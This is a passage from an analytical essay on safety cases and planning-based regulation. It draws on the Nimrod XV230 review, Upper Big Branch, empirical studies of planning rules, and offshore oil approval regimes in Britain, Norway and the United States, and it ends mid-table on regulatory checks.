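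The Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. Its makers fitted a duct for very hot air close to the fuel system, extended the duct around 1979, and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight around 1989. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct. The government published Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

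BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the Nimrod's safety case, a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it in 2005, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. All of this took place inside the defence system, and no outside regulator accepted the document. Haddon-Cave concluded that if BAE and the project team had prepared it with proper care, they would have found the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost.

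*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which explains how the fire hazard from the hot-air duct was missed. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the duct hazard was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's project team and its adviser, QinetiQ, were supposed to check BAE's work and had access to the reports they needed. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully or follow its own safety management plan, and later rated the duct hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

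In November 2004, a section of the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, were best placed to notice a mismatch between the safety case and the aircraft. But none of them had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this belief had reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. He still recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, but he wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

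### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more critical. When she advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases, and she argued against the idea. Her main objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is that asking a firm to argue for safety invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. She summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. In her view, people whose task is to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so, and the reviewers who read their argument suffer from the same bias. She thought most of the published safety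 cases she had seen were incorrect.

Leveson prefers rules that prescribe a procedure based on past experience. She wrote in the same thread that a firm required to follow a set process cannot choose which information the regulator sees. Other specialists share part of her worry. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) writes that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's findings.

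Defenders of safety cases have several replies. One member of the mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, argued that assessors read documents and judge evidence whether or not anyone calls the result a safety case, so any bias should affect them equally under both systems. This answers the half of the objection about people who review the evidence, but not Leveson's point about a set process, which concerns the people who choose the evidence.

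Peter Wilkinson helped develop Britain's offshore regime in the 1990s and later designed Australia's offshore safety regulator. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that confirmation bias matters and says this is why both countries depend on a regulator that rigorously challenges the case. He thinks Leveson relied too much on the Nimrod, which he calls a seriously flawed model. He also points out that a prescriptive rule rests on an argument too, that whoever follows the rule will be safe, and that this can be just as hard to prove.

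Some safety engineers want the challenge to begin before the regulator sees the document. They ask the writers to search systematically for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and to record each one with the evidence that answers it. They also propose writing a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. Under this method, BAE would have had to argue that the Nimrod could catch fire in flight and then show why it would not. It had no evidence to show this because the duct hazard was still open and unclassified.

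The method would help honest writers most. A firm that wants a quick approval can list only the doubts it can answer, so the case still needs a critic who gains nothing from its success. Leveson doubts that governments can supply enough such critics. By her figures from 2014, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had around 100 well-qualified staff for 105 installations, but the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also recalled a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. He had no answer when she asked how he could tell whether the calculations were reasonable.

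Wilkinson's defence depends on the kind of regulator that Leveson thinks the United States would not pay for, so they disagree less than their exchange suggests. Her objection is strongest where the regulator is weak. It has less force where the technology is too new for anyone to have written a reliable procedure, because there is little past experience to base rules on.

### Upper Big Branch and deliberate deceit

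On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. American law requires the operator of an underground coal mine to write a ventilation plan, get it approved by the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), and follow it. The plan covers how the mine will control dust and move enough air to carry away methane, an explosive gas. MSHA had approved the plan for Upper Big Branch.

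The plan called for working water sprays on the shearer, the machine that cut the coal. MSHA reported in 2011 that several sprays were missing and the cutting bits were worn. It concluded that the shearer had ignited a small amount of methane, and that the flame then set off coal dust, which spread the explosion through the mine. Federal rules, separate from the plan, required the company to cover the dust with enough crushed limestone to make it harmless, and the company had not done so. Massey disputed this account and blamed a sudden inflow of natural gas that it said it could not have foreseen.

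MSHA inspectors issued more than 500 citations and orders at the mine in 2009. But guards at the gate warned crews by radio when inspectors arrived, so the crews could correct or hide problems before the inspectors reached them. Giving such warnings is a crime under federal mining law. The company also recorded hazards in its internal production reports but left them out of the official books that inspectors read. A mine superintendent later pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct MSHA, and in 2015 a jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. In its 2012 review of its own work, MSHA also criticised its district office for missing serious problems that inspectors could have found despite the warnings.

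Massey's managers knew the rules and tried to hide their violations from inspectors. The Lac-Mégantic engineer seems to have believed his train would stay where he left it. A regulator needs different checks for these two kinds of conduct. To catch deceit, it needs evidence the firm cannot prepare in advance, such as findings from surprise visits, internal records seized before anyone can edit them, and testimony from workers legally protected from dismissal. Heavy penalties can also help, because people who are hiding something have already considered the chance of being caught.

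Drift from the plan is harder to deter when the people involved don't think they are doing anything dangerous. To correct it, someone has to watch ordinary work, ask the crew which steps they usually skip and why, and then either restore those steps or change the plan. Punishment can make this harder. Gunningham and Sinclair found that many middle managers resented close monitoring and responded by complying only superficially or by refusing to report safety tasks.

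Deception and sincere belief often occur together. BAE deliberately hid how much of the Nimrod work was unfinished, while the people who signed it off sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe. The miners who filled in their safety cards at home were making false records, but in Gunningham and Sinclair's account they did so because they had no faith that the cards would achieve anything. An inspector who sees only the completed cards cannot tell whether the miners thought about the hazards, filled in the cards at home, or had orders to conceal something. An inspector who has watched a shift begin will at least know when the miners wrote the cards.

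## Do planning requirements reduce harm?

A count of the mine safety cards would have looked satisfactory, so records like these can't show whether a planning rule prevents injuries. Some researchers have instead measured the harm itself: toxic releases, workplace injuries, contaminated chicken, diarrhoea and chemical accidents. Their main difficulty is finding a fair comparison. Governments usually impose a planning rule on a whole industry at once, leaving no similar firms without the rule to compare against. Firms that plan voluntarily may have been more careful to begin with.

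### Toxic chemicals in 14 states

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required factories to review their production processes and plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. The other states did not, which allowed an unusually good comparison. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this difference to study just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. She compared changes in toxic releases over time rather than their levels, because the states that adopted these laws may have had cleaner or dirtier factories from the start. For example, if releases fell by 30% in the planning states and by 20% elsewhere, this method would attribute only the 10-percentage-point difference to the laws.

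Bennear found that plants under the planning laws cut their total releases, measured in pounds, by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means changing a process so that it produces less waste. This second result matters because the planning was supposed to cause such changes, and without them a local recession could plausibly have explained the fall in releases.

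One weakness is that the states chose to adopt these laws. A legislature worried enough about toxic chemicals to require plans may also have funded technical advice or more inspectors, and a comparison of trends cannot separate the effects of measures introduced at the same time.

A more serious problem is that the figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants report their own releases. Suppose a plant releases 100,000 pounds a year but measures poorly and reports 80,000. A planning law makes it study its processes, and it cuts its real releases to 90,000 and reports them correctly. Pollution has fallen by 10%, but the database shows a rise of 12.5%. The database can also overstate progress if the manager who promised a reduction chooses the method for estimating it. Total pounds are also a crude measure, since a pound of a mild solvent counts as much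 as a pound of a potent carcinogen.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* examines this problem and concludes that closer monitoring could raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify the numbers. Using differences in the timing and content of states' pollution prevention programmes, it found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. This supports Bennear's conclusion, but both studies rely on what plants reported.

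### California's workplace safety programmes

Since July 1991, California has required every employer to have a written Injury and Illness Prevention Program. *Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a model document on San Francisco's city website, lists the elements, including assessing hazards, investigating accidents, correcting hazards and training workers. The employer must keep a copy at the worksite but does not need anyone to approve it.

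Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues studied the rule for RAND, an American research organisation, in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2012). Their study is especially useful because California's inspectors can cite an employer for having no written programme or for failing to carry out a particular part of one. Researchers can therefore check separately whether injuries fall when an employer adopts a written programme and when it starts carrying out the measures the programme is supposed to contain.

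In about two-thirds of the inspections that found a breach of the rule, inspectors cited only the section that requires a written programme. The 2011 draft by Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues explains this with accounts from senior officials, who said that inspectors often asked only whether the employer had the document. One official said, "You either have your piece of paper or you don't." Employers could buy a ready-made programme that took little or no thought, and the median penalty for not having one was $140.

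The draft compares injury rates in the year before an inspection with rates in the two years after it. It compares workplaces where inspectors found a given violation with inspected workplaces where they did not, adjusting for industry, year and whether the employer paid a penalty. Mendeloff and colleagues analysed accident investigations separately because employers often take more care over safety after a serious accident. The table converts their estimates from a logarithmic scale to percentages. Each *p* value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the citation had no effect.

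| Violation cited | Change after other inspections (475 workplaces) | Change after accident investigations (441 workplaces) |
|---|---|---|
| **No written programme** | +16% (*p* = 0.26) | +9% (*p* = 0.55) |
| **Any specific part, but not the document** | −20% (*p* = 0.07) | −10% (*p* = 0.31) |
| **Finding and evaluating hazards** | +2% (*p* = 0.98) | −48% (*p* = 0.01) |
| **Investigating accidents** | −24% (*p* = 0.38) | −7% (*p* = 0.83) |
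| **Training workers** | −36% (*p* = 0.08) | −24% (*p* = 0.07) |

Follow-up inspections found compliance rates above 90% after a citation, so most employers cited for having no programme presumably adopted one, yet the study found no fall in their injuries. Where inspectors cited a failure to carry out a specific part of the programme, injuries fell by about a fifth, and the estimate in RAND's final report was more than 20%. Training had the most consistent effect, with similar results after both kinds of inspection.

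The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 20% fall, calculated from the *p* value, runs from a fall of about 37% to a rise of about 2%. Mendeloff and colleagues also ran the test on injury data from workers' compensation reports and found no effect from any kind of citation. Officials estimated that about a quarter of the required reports never reached that database, which could hide a real effect, but the result is still evidence against the rule's effectiveness. The citations were also not random. An inspector who notices that nobody has trained the workers has probably inspected the whole workplace more closely, and training violations brought the highest penalties. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a thorough inspection or a large fine.

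The study also compared employers' injury records before the inspection. Employers who had failed to train workers or investigate accidents had worse records than those who complied, but employers without a written programme had better records. The latter were mostly small, and small firms are known to report a smaller share of their injuries, so Mendeloff and colleagues suspected under-reporting. Inspectors did find about twice as many violations at these workplaces as at others.

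Under-reporting has confused this debate before. In 1998, when the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was considering a national programme rule, a Senate committee chairman asked why Washington, Hawaii and California had such high injury rates if the programmes they required worked so well. But all three states had among the lowest workplace death rates in the country. An employer can leave a sprained back out of the log much more easily than a death, so a high injury rate may partly reflect honest reporting. Mendeloff and colleagues compared death rates and found no improvement in California relative to other states after 1991. This test is weak because inspectors reached little more than 1% of the state's workplaces a year, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

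Inspectors cited the specific parts of the rule in only 5% of inspections. The draft used a 26% reduction, higher than the one in the table, to estimate that these citations prevented between 36 and 120 injuries a year in the industries it covered. The rule may have prevented many more at workplaces that complied without a citation, but nobody knows how many employers did so. According to Insurance Journal (2012), the researchers had themselves asked whether more firms had problems that inspectors missed. The former head of the state's safety agency defended the programme a few days after that report.

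OSHA has claimed larger effects, and *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014) quotes its estimate that injuries fall by 15% to 35% at employers who adopt a programme. But employers who adopt one willingly are likely to carry it out, so the estimate is weak evidence about those who buy a document to avoid a $140 penalty. A Spanish study followed 556 small companies in Valencia that had adopted prevention plans and 633 that had not for more than three years, but *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, rated its quality as low.

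### Salmonella in American chicken

Food regulators can measure results more directly, because a laboratory can test a carcass without relying on the plant's records. In 1993, undercooked beef patties served at the restaurant chain Jack in the Box killed four children and made 732 other people ill. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects American meat, responded with *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), which required meat and poultry plants to write HACCP plans. The rule took effect in stages between January 1998 and January 2000.

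The share of chicken carcasses contaminated with salmonella fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, according to a model by Williams and Ebel summarised in NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter. They estimated that this drop prevented at least 190,000 cases of salmonellosis in 2000 compared with 1995.

These are big numbers, but they only compare one year with another. The rule applied to the whole country, so there is no group of exempt plants to compare against. The rule also required much more than planning. FSIS made slaughter plants test carcasses for generic *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination, and set limits on Salmonella that plants had to meet. In the National Academies' terms, this added a narrow rule on ends to a broad rule on means. A plant could have followed a useless HACCP plan perfectly and still had to clean up its production line to meet the Salmonella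 limits.

The USDA Economic Research Service estimated that process regulations accounted for about a third of the reduction in positive Salmonella samples, and actions managers chose themselves for about two-thirds. The split varied by plant. Regulation accounted for half or more of the control over Salmonella in about a quarter of plants, and for all of it in some. This variation fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which only some firms need the law to make them act.

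Illness does not seem to have kept falling. Ollinger and Bovay (2015) reported no evidence of further reductions in chicken-related salmonellosis after 2000. Plants may have made the cheapest improvements first, and a plant whose plan already satisfies the inspector has little reason to look for more. The most recent large study, *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (Williams, Ebel and colleagues, 2020), measured contamination instead of illness. It examined more than 650,000 samples that FSIS took between 2000 and 2018, along with roughly 100,000 samples from shops. Salmonella became less common overall, but the trend changed direction over time and differed between products. Williams and colleagues concluded that they could not identify the causes of these changes from the data.

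### Drinking water in Iceland

Iceland adapted the same method for drinking water. In 1995, it classed water as food and made utilities write water safety plans, which identify how contamination could enter the supply and how staff will prevent it. Larger utilities used a version of HACCP and smaller ones used a simpler five-step model, according to *Icelandic experience with water safety plans*, which covers 16 utilities serving about two-thirds of the population.

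By 2012, several countries required water safety plans and the World Health Organization had recommended them since 2004, but there was little systematic evidence that they worked. *Benefits of Water Safety Plans*, a 2012 study by the Icelandic researchers Gunnarsdottir, Gardarsson and colleagues, compared records from before and after utilities introduced their plans. The water became measurably less contaminated, utilities complied more often with drinking water standards, and clinics recorded significantly fewer cases of diarrhoea.

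The illness figures came from primary health care centres, which had no reason to make a water utility look good, so under-reporting by the regulated firm is much less of a concern than in the pollution and injury studies. But people catch diarrhoea in many ways besides drinking water. A before-and-after comparison can also include the effects of other improvements, such as new pipes or better treatment of wells, and so overstate the plan's effect. The plan sometimes leads to these improvements, though, since a utility may replace a pipe because its hazard analysis found a leak.

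Iceland is also a favourable place to try water safety plans because its groundwater is high quality, so a utility can do a lot of good by keeping contamination out. A city that draws on a polluted river also has to remove contamination, which may take expensive equipment that a plan alone won't provide. Evidence from other countries about the effect of these plans on health remains weak.

### A chemical industry code without a regulator

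Chemical companies have also made planning promises to each other through Responsible Care, the programme of the main American chemical trade association. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) reports that the programme requires managers to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency response plan, train employees and tell the surrounding community about the risks. These requirements resemble those of a planning law, but no government approves or enforces the plans.

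*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), an early evaluation by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that members of Responsible Care improved their pollution records no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. King and Lenox took this as a warning that firms can join a code to benefit from its reputation and then do little if nobody punishes them.

Economists who later studied accidents reached a very different result. Using data on 1,867 firms that owned 2,963 American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that taking part in Responsible Care reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. For accidents related to process safety and to violations of the programme's codes, they estimated a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, or 85.9%.

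The researchers may disagree partly because they measured different harms. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment, stops production and can kill its staff, so a firm that finds a cheap way to prevent one has good reason to use it. Routine pollution mostly harms other people. The firm's net payoff from acting on its plan, which Coglianese and Lazer call *M*, is therefore more likely to be positive for accidents and negative for pollution. A voluntary code could then work for accidents but fail for pollution, because it has no equivalent of *P₂*, the penalty for making a plan and not acting on it.

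The results also depend on the method, because companies choose whether to join, and those that join may differ from the rest in ways that affect their record. If firms under pressure over poor performance are more likely to sign up, a simple comparison will make the programme look worse than it is. The accident researchers tried to correct for this by using the regulatory pressure a firm faced over its pollution as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes a firm's chance of joining but affects the outcome in no other way. The estimate is valid only if this pressure did not affect accidents directly. A company under scrutiny for pollution might well repair leaking valves, hire a better plant manager or review its storage tanks, and each of these could also prevent an accident. The estimated effect of Responsible Care would then include improvements that regulators had caused.

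The same researchers also used propensity score matching, which pairs members with non-members that looked similarly likely to join, and found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. This is a fall of around 15% from the accident rate implied by their main estimate, about 4.3 per 100 plants. Matching can only allow for differences that researchers can observe, so it isn't obviously the better method, but neither figure should be quoted alone when changing the method cuts the estimate from 69% to 15%. The 5.75 figure also raises doubt because, if those accidents are a subset of all accidents, they should not fall by more than the total unless other kinds of accident became more common. Even the smaller reduction would be worth having, since the researchers valued the losses avoided at $180 million a year.

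### What the estimates have in common

Most of these studies found less harm after firms had to plan or agreed to. The American pollution study, which has the best comparison group, and the Icelandic study, which has the most independent measure of harm, both found a reduction, so it is hard to dismiss planning rules as paperwork. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the largest estimates come from the most doubtful comparisons. The estimated fall in Salmonella had no comparison group behind it, and the estimated fall in chemical accidents shrank by more than three-quarters under a different method.

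Only the California study measured the effect of having a written plan separately from the effect of carrying it out, and it found a benefit only from carrying it out. That result rests on a few hundred workplaces, but it fits what Gunningham and Sinclair saw at the Australian mines. Food plants had to pass a test of the product as well as write a plan. A government that requires a plan and checks only that it exists is therefore adopting the part of these regimes with the least evidence behind it.

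All of these studies also counted harms that happen often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in accidents, a study that compares two groups of equal size needs roughly 350 accidents in the group without the rule. At 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, 1,000 plants would have that many in about eight years. If an accident happens once in every 1,000 years of operating a plant, it would take the same 1,000 plants about 350 years. Such studies therefore cannot show whether planning prevents a disaster like Piper Alpha. A good record on minor injuries is weak evidence that it does, because a firm can train its workers to lift boxes properly and still misjudge the hazard that would destroy the plant.

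None of these estimates measures the effect of approval. California's employers and American meat plants don't need approval before they start work, and the 1996 meat rule moved away from an older system in which FSIS approved production decisions. Massachusetts, whose toxics law is of the kind Bennear studied, relies on planners hired by the firms. Iceland's utilities write their plans under a law that also provides for regular outside control by the regulator, but the researchers measured outcomes after the plans were introduced and did not isolate the effect of approval. Responsible Care has no regulator. The regimes in which a firm must wait for an official's consent, such as offshore oil in Britain, mostly deal with accidents too rare for this kind of estimate.

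## Does approval add anything to planning?

Offshore oil is a good industry for studying the effect of approval, because Britain, Norway and the United States all make operators analyse their own hazards and run a safety management system, but differ in what the regulator does before work starts. In Britain, work can't start until the regulator accepts the operator's safety case. In Norway, the regulator gives a "consent", which it insists is not an approval. Since the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the United States has required operators to have a safety management system and get it audited, but no official has to review it before work starts.

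### Acceptance in Britain

Britain gave operators until the end of November 1995 to get a safety case accepted for every installation, after which operating without one became an offence. Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* described assessing all the cases as a "huge undertaking" for the regulator. The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, also require an independent and competent person to examine the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident. That person cannot have been responsible for anything they examine. A good British safety record could therefore be due as much to these examiners as to the officials who accept the safety cases.

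For HSE's 2019 review of the regime, Burger (2019) surveyed and interviewed operators, safety representatives and HSE's own inspectors, as reported in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*. Most thought a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards, and HSE judged the regime still "fit for purpose". But the respondents all worked under the British system, which the industry had helped to design, and few could have compared it with a system without an acceptance step. They also thought the 2015 rules had made only "minimal improvements" on those of 2005.

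Burger's cost figures are more informative. Moving 320 installations to the 2015 rules cost operators about £43 million, or roughly £134,000 per installation. The regulator charged about £2.6 million to assess the new submissions, or roughly £8,000 per installation. These figures cover only one revision of the rules, but they suggest that official review costs much less than the work firms do to prepare for it.

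### Consent in Norway

Norway began with detailed rules and inspections. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Safety and Responsibility*, a 2017 guide by the regulator, explains why it gave them up. Companies corrected the faults that inspectors found but did not look for the causes, and they did not come to see safety as their own responsibility. Guidelines issued in 1979 put that responsibility on the companies, according to Havtil's *Early years*. (Havtil is the regulator's present name.)

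A Norwegian operator still needs the regulator's consent at eight milestones, such as before exploration drilling, before starting to use a platform and before a major modification. Consent expresses the regulator's confidence that the operator can do the work safely and within the rules. It does not approve the platform, its equipment or its procedures. The 2017 guide gives the reason in one sentence: "Any regulatory approval would shift responsibility to the government." (The energy ministry does approve plans for developing an oil field, but that is a separate decision.)

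This distinction makes less difference to an operator than it might seem. Norway does not vouch for the plan, but it can still refuse consent, and an operator cannot start without consent. Drilling rigs need a similar document, called an acknowledgement of compliance, and in June 2024 the trade magazine Offshore reported that Havtil had rejected an application for one of Shelf Drilling's rigs.

The Goliat platform in the Barents Sea shows how this can go wrong. *The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the PSA's follow-up* (2019), by Norway's state auditors, found that the regulator knew in January 2016 that Eni, the operator, had no complete overview of the work still to do. The regulator gave consent anyway, on condition that Eni finish the planned work and document that it had met specific requirements, including control of ignition sources (anything that could set fire to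 leaking gas). The regulator then met the companies to hear about their progress, but it asked for no other documentation and did not check the work.

Equinor, which owned part of Goliat, had meanwhile reviewed the platform itself and found it very uncertain how much work the ignition sources still needed. The regulator never asked for Equinor's report. Eni claimed to have corrected the serious breaches when it had not. In autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical system, inspectors again found poor control of ignition sources and ordered Eni to stop production on the platform, which had been running for a year and a half. Per-Kristian Foss, the auditor general, told a Norwegian newspaper that the regulator had not checked whether companies made the corrections it ordered, according to newsinenglish.no's *Auditor slams oil safety regulator* (2019).

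The responsible minister replied that Goliat and the three other cases in the audit were unusually demanding and did not represent the regulator's overall work. The auditors had picked cases that needed close attention, so the audit cannot show how often consent fails. But the auditors pointed out that the regulator had watched these sites more closely than most.

Goliat is weak evidence for replacing consent with formal approval, because California's wildfire regulator did approve plans and also attached conditions that it did not enforce. Both regulators could have withheld permission until the company had done the work, but they gave it first and lost most of their leverage.

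### Audits in the United States

The National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023) compares the American rules for offshore safety management systems, introduced after the 2010 disaster, with practice in the North Sea. Reviewing each system before the operator uses it can burden the regulator heavily. Without that review, a deficient system may go unnoticed until an audit, which happens every three years, or a major failure. An operator could therefore work for up to three years under a plan that a competent reviewer would have sent back.

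The United States does review some plans, however. For production in water at least 1,000 feet deep, an operator must also propose and explain its system in a Deep Water Operations Plan, which the National Academies committee considers similar to a safety case. The country differs from Britain and Norway in other ways. Contractors do 80% or more of the offshore work, but the regulator's authority is mainly over the operators who hire them. Its inspectors have long experience checking equipment but much less experience judging how a company manages risk. If American platforms had more accidents than British ones, any of these differences could be the reason.

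### What accident and leak data can show

Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, found that the three countries were converging on a similar mixture of strict liability, detailed rules and management-based regulation. She found theoretical support for the management-based part but little data, and what there was called into question whether it worked better than detailed rules. She compared planning with detailed rules, so her study does not isolate the effect of approval either.

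Bennear also found that countries tended to adopt the management-based approach after a serious accident. This makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. A country that changes its rules after its worst year will probably have fewer deaths in the next few years even if the new rules have no effect, because very bad years are rare.

Other things change at the same time as the rules. The United States introduced a well control rule as well as management systems, and in 2016 it began requiring operators to report certain equipment failures to a national database. A rise in reported failures after 2016 could mean that equipment was getting worse or only that companies had started reporting. Reporting near misses remained voluntary, and companies representing 90% of offshore production took more than a decade to join, partly because they feared lawyers would use the information against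 them.

Norway's regulator began its annual survey of risk in 1999–2000, two decades after guidelines moved responsibility to the companies, so there are no earlier survey figures for comparison. The survey does show that much besides approval affects safety. The auditors reported that safety had improved for many years but that some measures worsened after oil prices fell in 2014, although operators still needed the same consents.

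Major accidents are too rare to show whether approval adds anything to planning. The auditors counted none in the Norwegian regulator's area between 1985 and their report, about 33 years. This record rules out very frequent disasters but little more, because even if major accidents happened at random and on average once every 11 years, there would be a 5% chance of 33 years without one.

Leak data are more useful for deciding where to inspect. The Norwegian regulator knew that Equinor's onshore plant at Mongstad had repeated gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog. In 2016 the regulator audited the plant's maintenance system but did not check the equipment, and the plant had a serious leak later that year.

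### What a regulator gains by approving

The strongest reason to require permission before an activity starts is that the firm then has to make the case for starting. Before a platform produces oil, the operator has to convince the regulator that it is ready, but once production begins, the regulator has to justify stopping a business that earns money every day. The Norwegian regulator could halt an activity immediately, but it ordered only one suspension of operations in the period of the audit, mainly 2013 to 2017, and it never imposed a fine.

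Needing approval also gives the firm a reason to disclose what it knows. British officials can question an operator and withhold acceptance until they get an adequate answer. Le Coze and Journé explain in *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* that in France, where consultants write most safety cases for hazardous plants, inspectors can demand a critical review by another expert. The company chooses and pays that expert, which weakens the check, but the review still gives inspectors a second technical opinion.

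Approval can also settle the wording that the regulator can enforce later. Norway manages much of this without approval. If an operator changes its activity in a way that breaches the assumptions behind its consent, it must tell the regulator, Havtil, which can then order a correction or require a new consent. Havtil needs a clear record of what the operator promised to do this, but it doesn't need to have endorsed the promise.

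### What approval can cost

Waiting for a regulator's decision delays useful work as well as dangerous work, and it can delay safety improvements. According to Oil & Gas UK, a British operator must get any material change to its safety case accepted before the change takes effect. This stops operators from quietly weakening a plan, but it also gives an engineer who finds a better method a reason to leave the plan alone or to describe the change as minor.

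An accepted plan can also become outdated, because British acceptance lasts for the life of the installation, although operators must review the whole case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary (HSE, *Thorough Reviews*). Some of Burger's respondents complained that safety cases kept growing and were becoming harder to use. Burger does not blame acceptance for this, but a firm trying to satisfy an assessor has more reason to add pages than to remove them.

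Acceptance is also weak evidence of compliance. Astutis, a safety training company, reports that HSE found 616 non-compliance issues offshore in 2024 and issued 23 formal notices. Most of these problems presumably arose at installations with an accepted safety case, since no installation may operate without one.

### Approval as a legal defence

A firm may treat approval as proof that it took reasonable care, and a court may agree. The National Academies committee notes that compliance with specific technical standards is usually a strong defence in liability cases, while a duty to run a management system leaves liability less clear. California's wildfire law gives this kind of protection to utilities with a safety certification, which requires an approved plan.

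The best-known American court decisions on this question concern medical products. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a patient's claims over a catheter that had burst during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter after its most demanding review, and a federal statute prevented states from adding their own safety requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that had received a much lighter review. So at least for medical devices, how much an official's decision protects a manufacturer from patients' claims has depended on how thorough the review was.

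The court reached a different result for drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The manufacturer argued that it could not be liable for an inadequate warning because the agency had approved the label. The court disagreed, partly because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for permission. By the same reasoning, a firm that must wait for approval before changing its safety plan has a better excuse for keeping a bad one. But these rulings interpret particular statutes and do not settle how a court would treat an accepted safety case.

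BP had an approved spill plan, yet by 2019 it estimated that the disaster would cost it $67 billion, including criminal and civil penalties.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much an outsider can learn from an approval. Suppose 100 firms submit plans and 70 of the plans are sound, meaning that they would control the hazards if staff followed them. Reviewers pass 95% of the sound plans and 60% of the unsound ones. On average, they approve 66.5 sound plans and 18 unsound ones, or 84.5 in total. About 79% of the approved plans are sound, compared with 70% of all plans.

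Now suppose that 60% of firms with sound plans follow them. Then 47% of approved firms have a sound plan and follow it, compared with 42% of all firms. Approved firms are only slightly more likely to be following a sound plan, and more than half of them are not.

The next table changes one or two of these invented numbers at a time.

| | Approved plans that are sound | Approved firms with a sound plan in use |
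|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 79% | 47% |
| **Reviewers pass every sound plan** | 80% | 48% |
| **Reviewers pass only 20% of unsound plans** | 92% | 55% |
| **Reviewers pass no unsound plans** | 100% | 60% |
| **90% of firms with sound plans follow them** | 79% | 71% |
| **Reviewers pass 20% of unsound plans, and 90% of firms with sound plans follow them** | 92% | 83% |

To make approval better evidence that a plan is sound, reviewers have to reject more unsound plans, because approving every sound one barely helps. But if only 60% of firms follow their plans, even perfect reviewers cannot raise the last column above 60%. In this example, getting more firms to follow their plans helps more than perfecting the review.

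In the example so far, approval only filters out plans, but a refusal can also lead a firm to improve its plan. Suppose that every firm the reviewers turn away returns with a sound plan and gets it approved. All 100 firms then operate, 82 of them with sound plans, and 49 have a sound plan in use, compared with 42 without review. This gain depends on the reviewers explaining what was wrong and the firm fixing more than the wording.

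Approval could also change the share of firms that follow their plans. That share could rise above 60% if inspectors use the approved text to hold firms to their promises, or fall below it if firms write long documents to satisfy assessors and staff stop reading them. In the original example, a fall from 60% to about 53% among approved firms would cancel the advantage of approval.

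## Which checks find the difference between plan and practice?

If some firms don't follow their approved plans, a regulator needs a way to tell which. It can read documents, visit the site, watch a drill, rely on an outside auditor, study accident figures or listen to staff. But a firm can do well on any of these checks without becoming safer.

| Check | What it can observe | How a firm can pass without being safer |
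|---|---|---|
| **Desk review** | What the firm wrote and any records it sent | Describe a correction and never make it |
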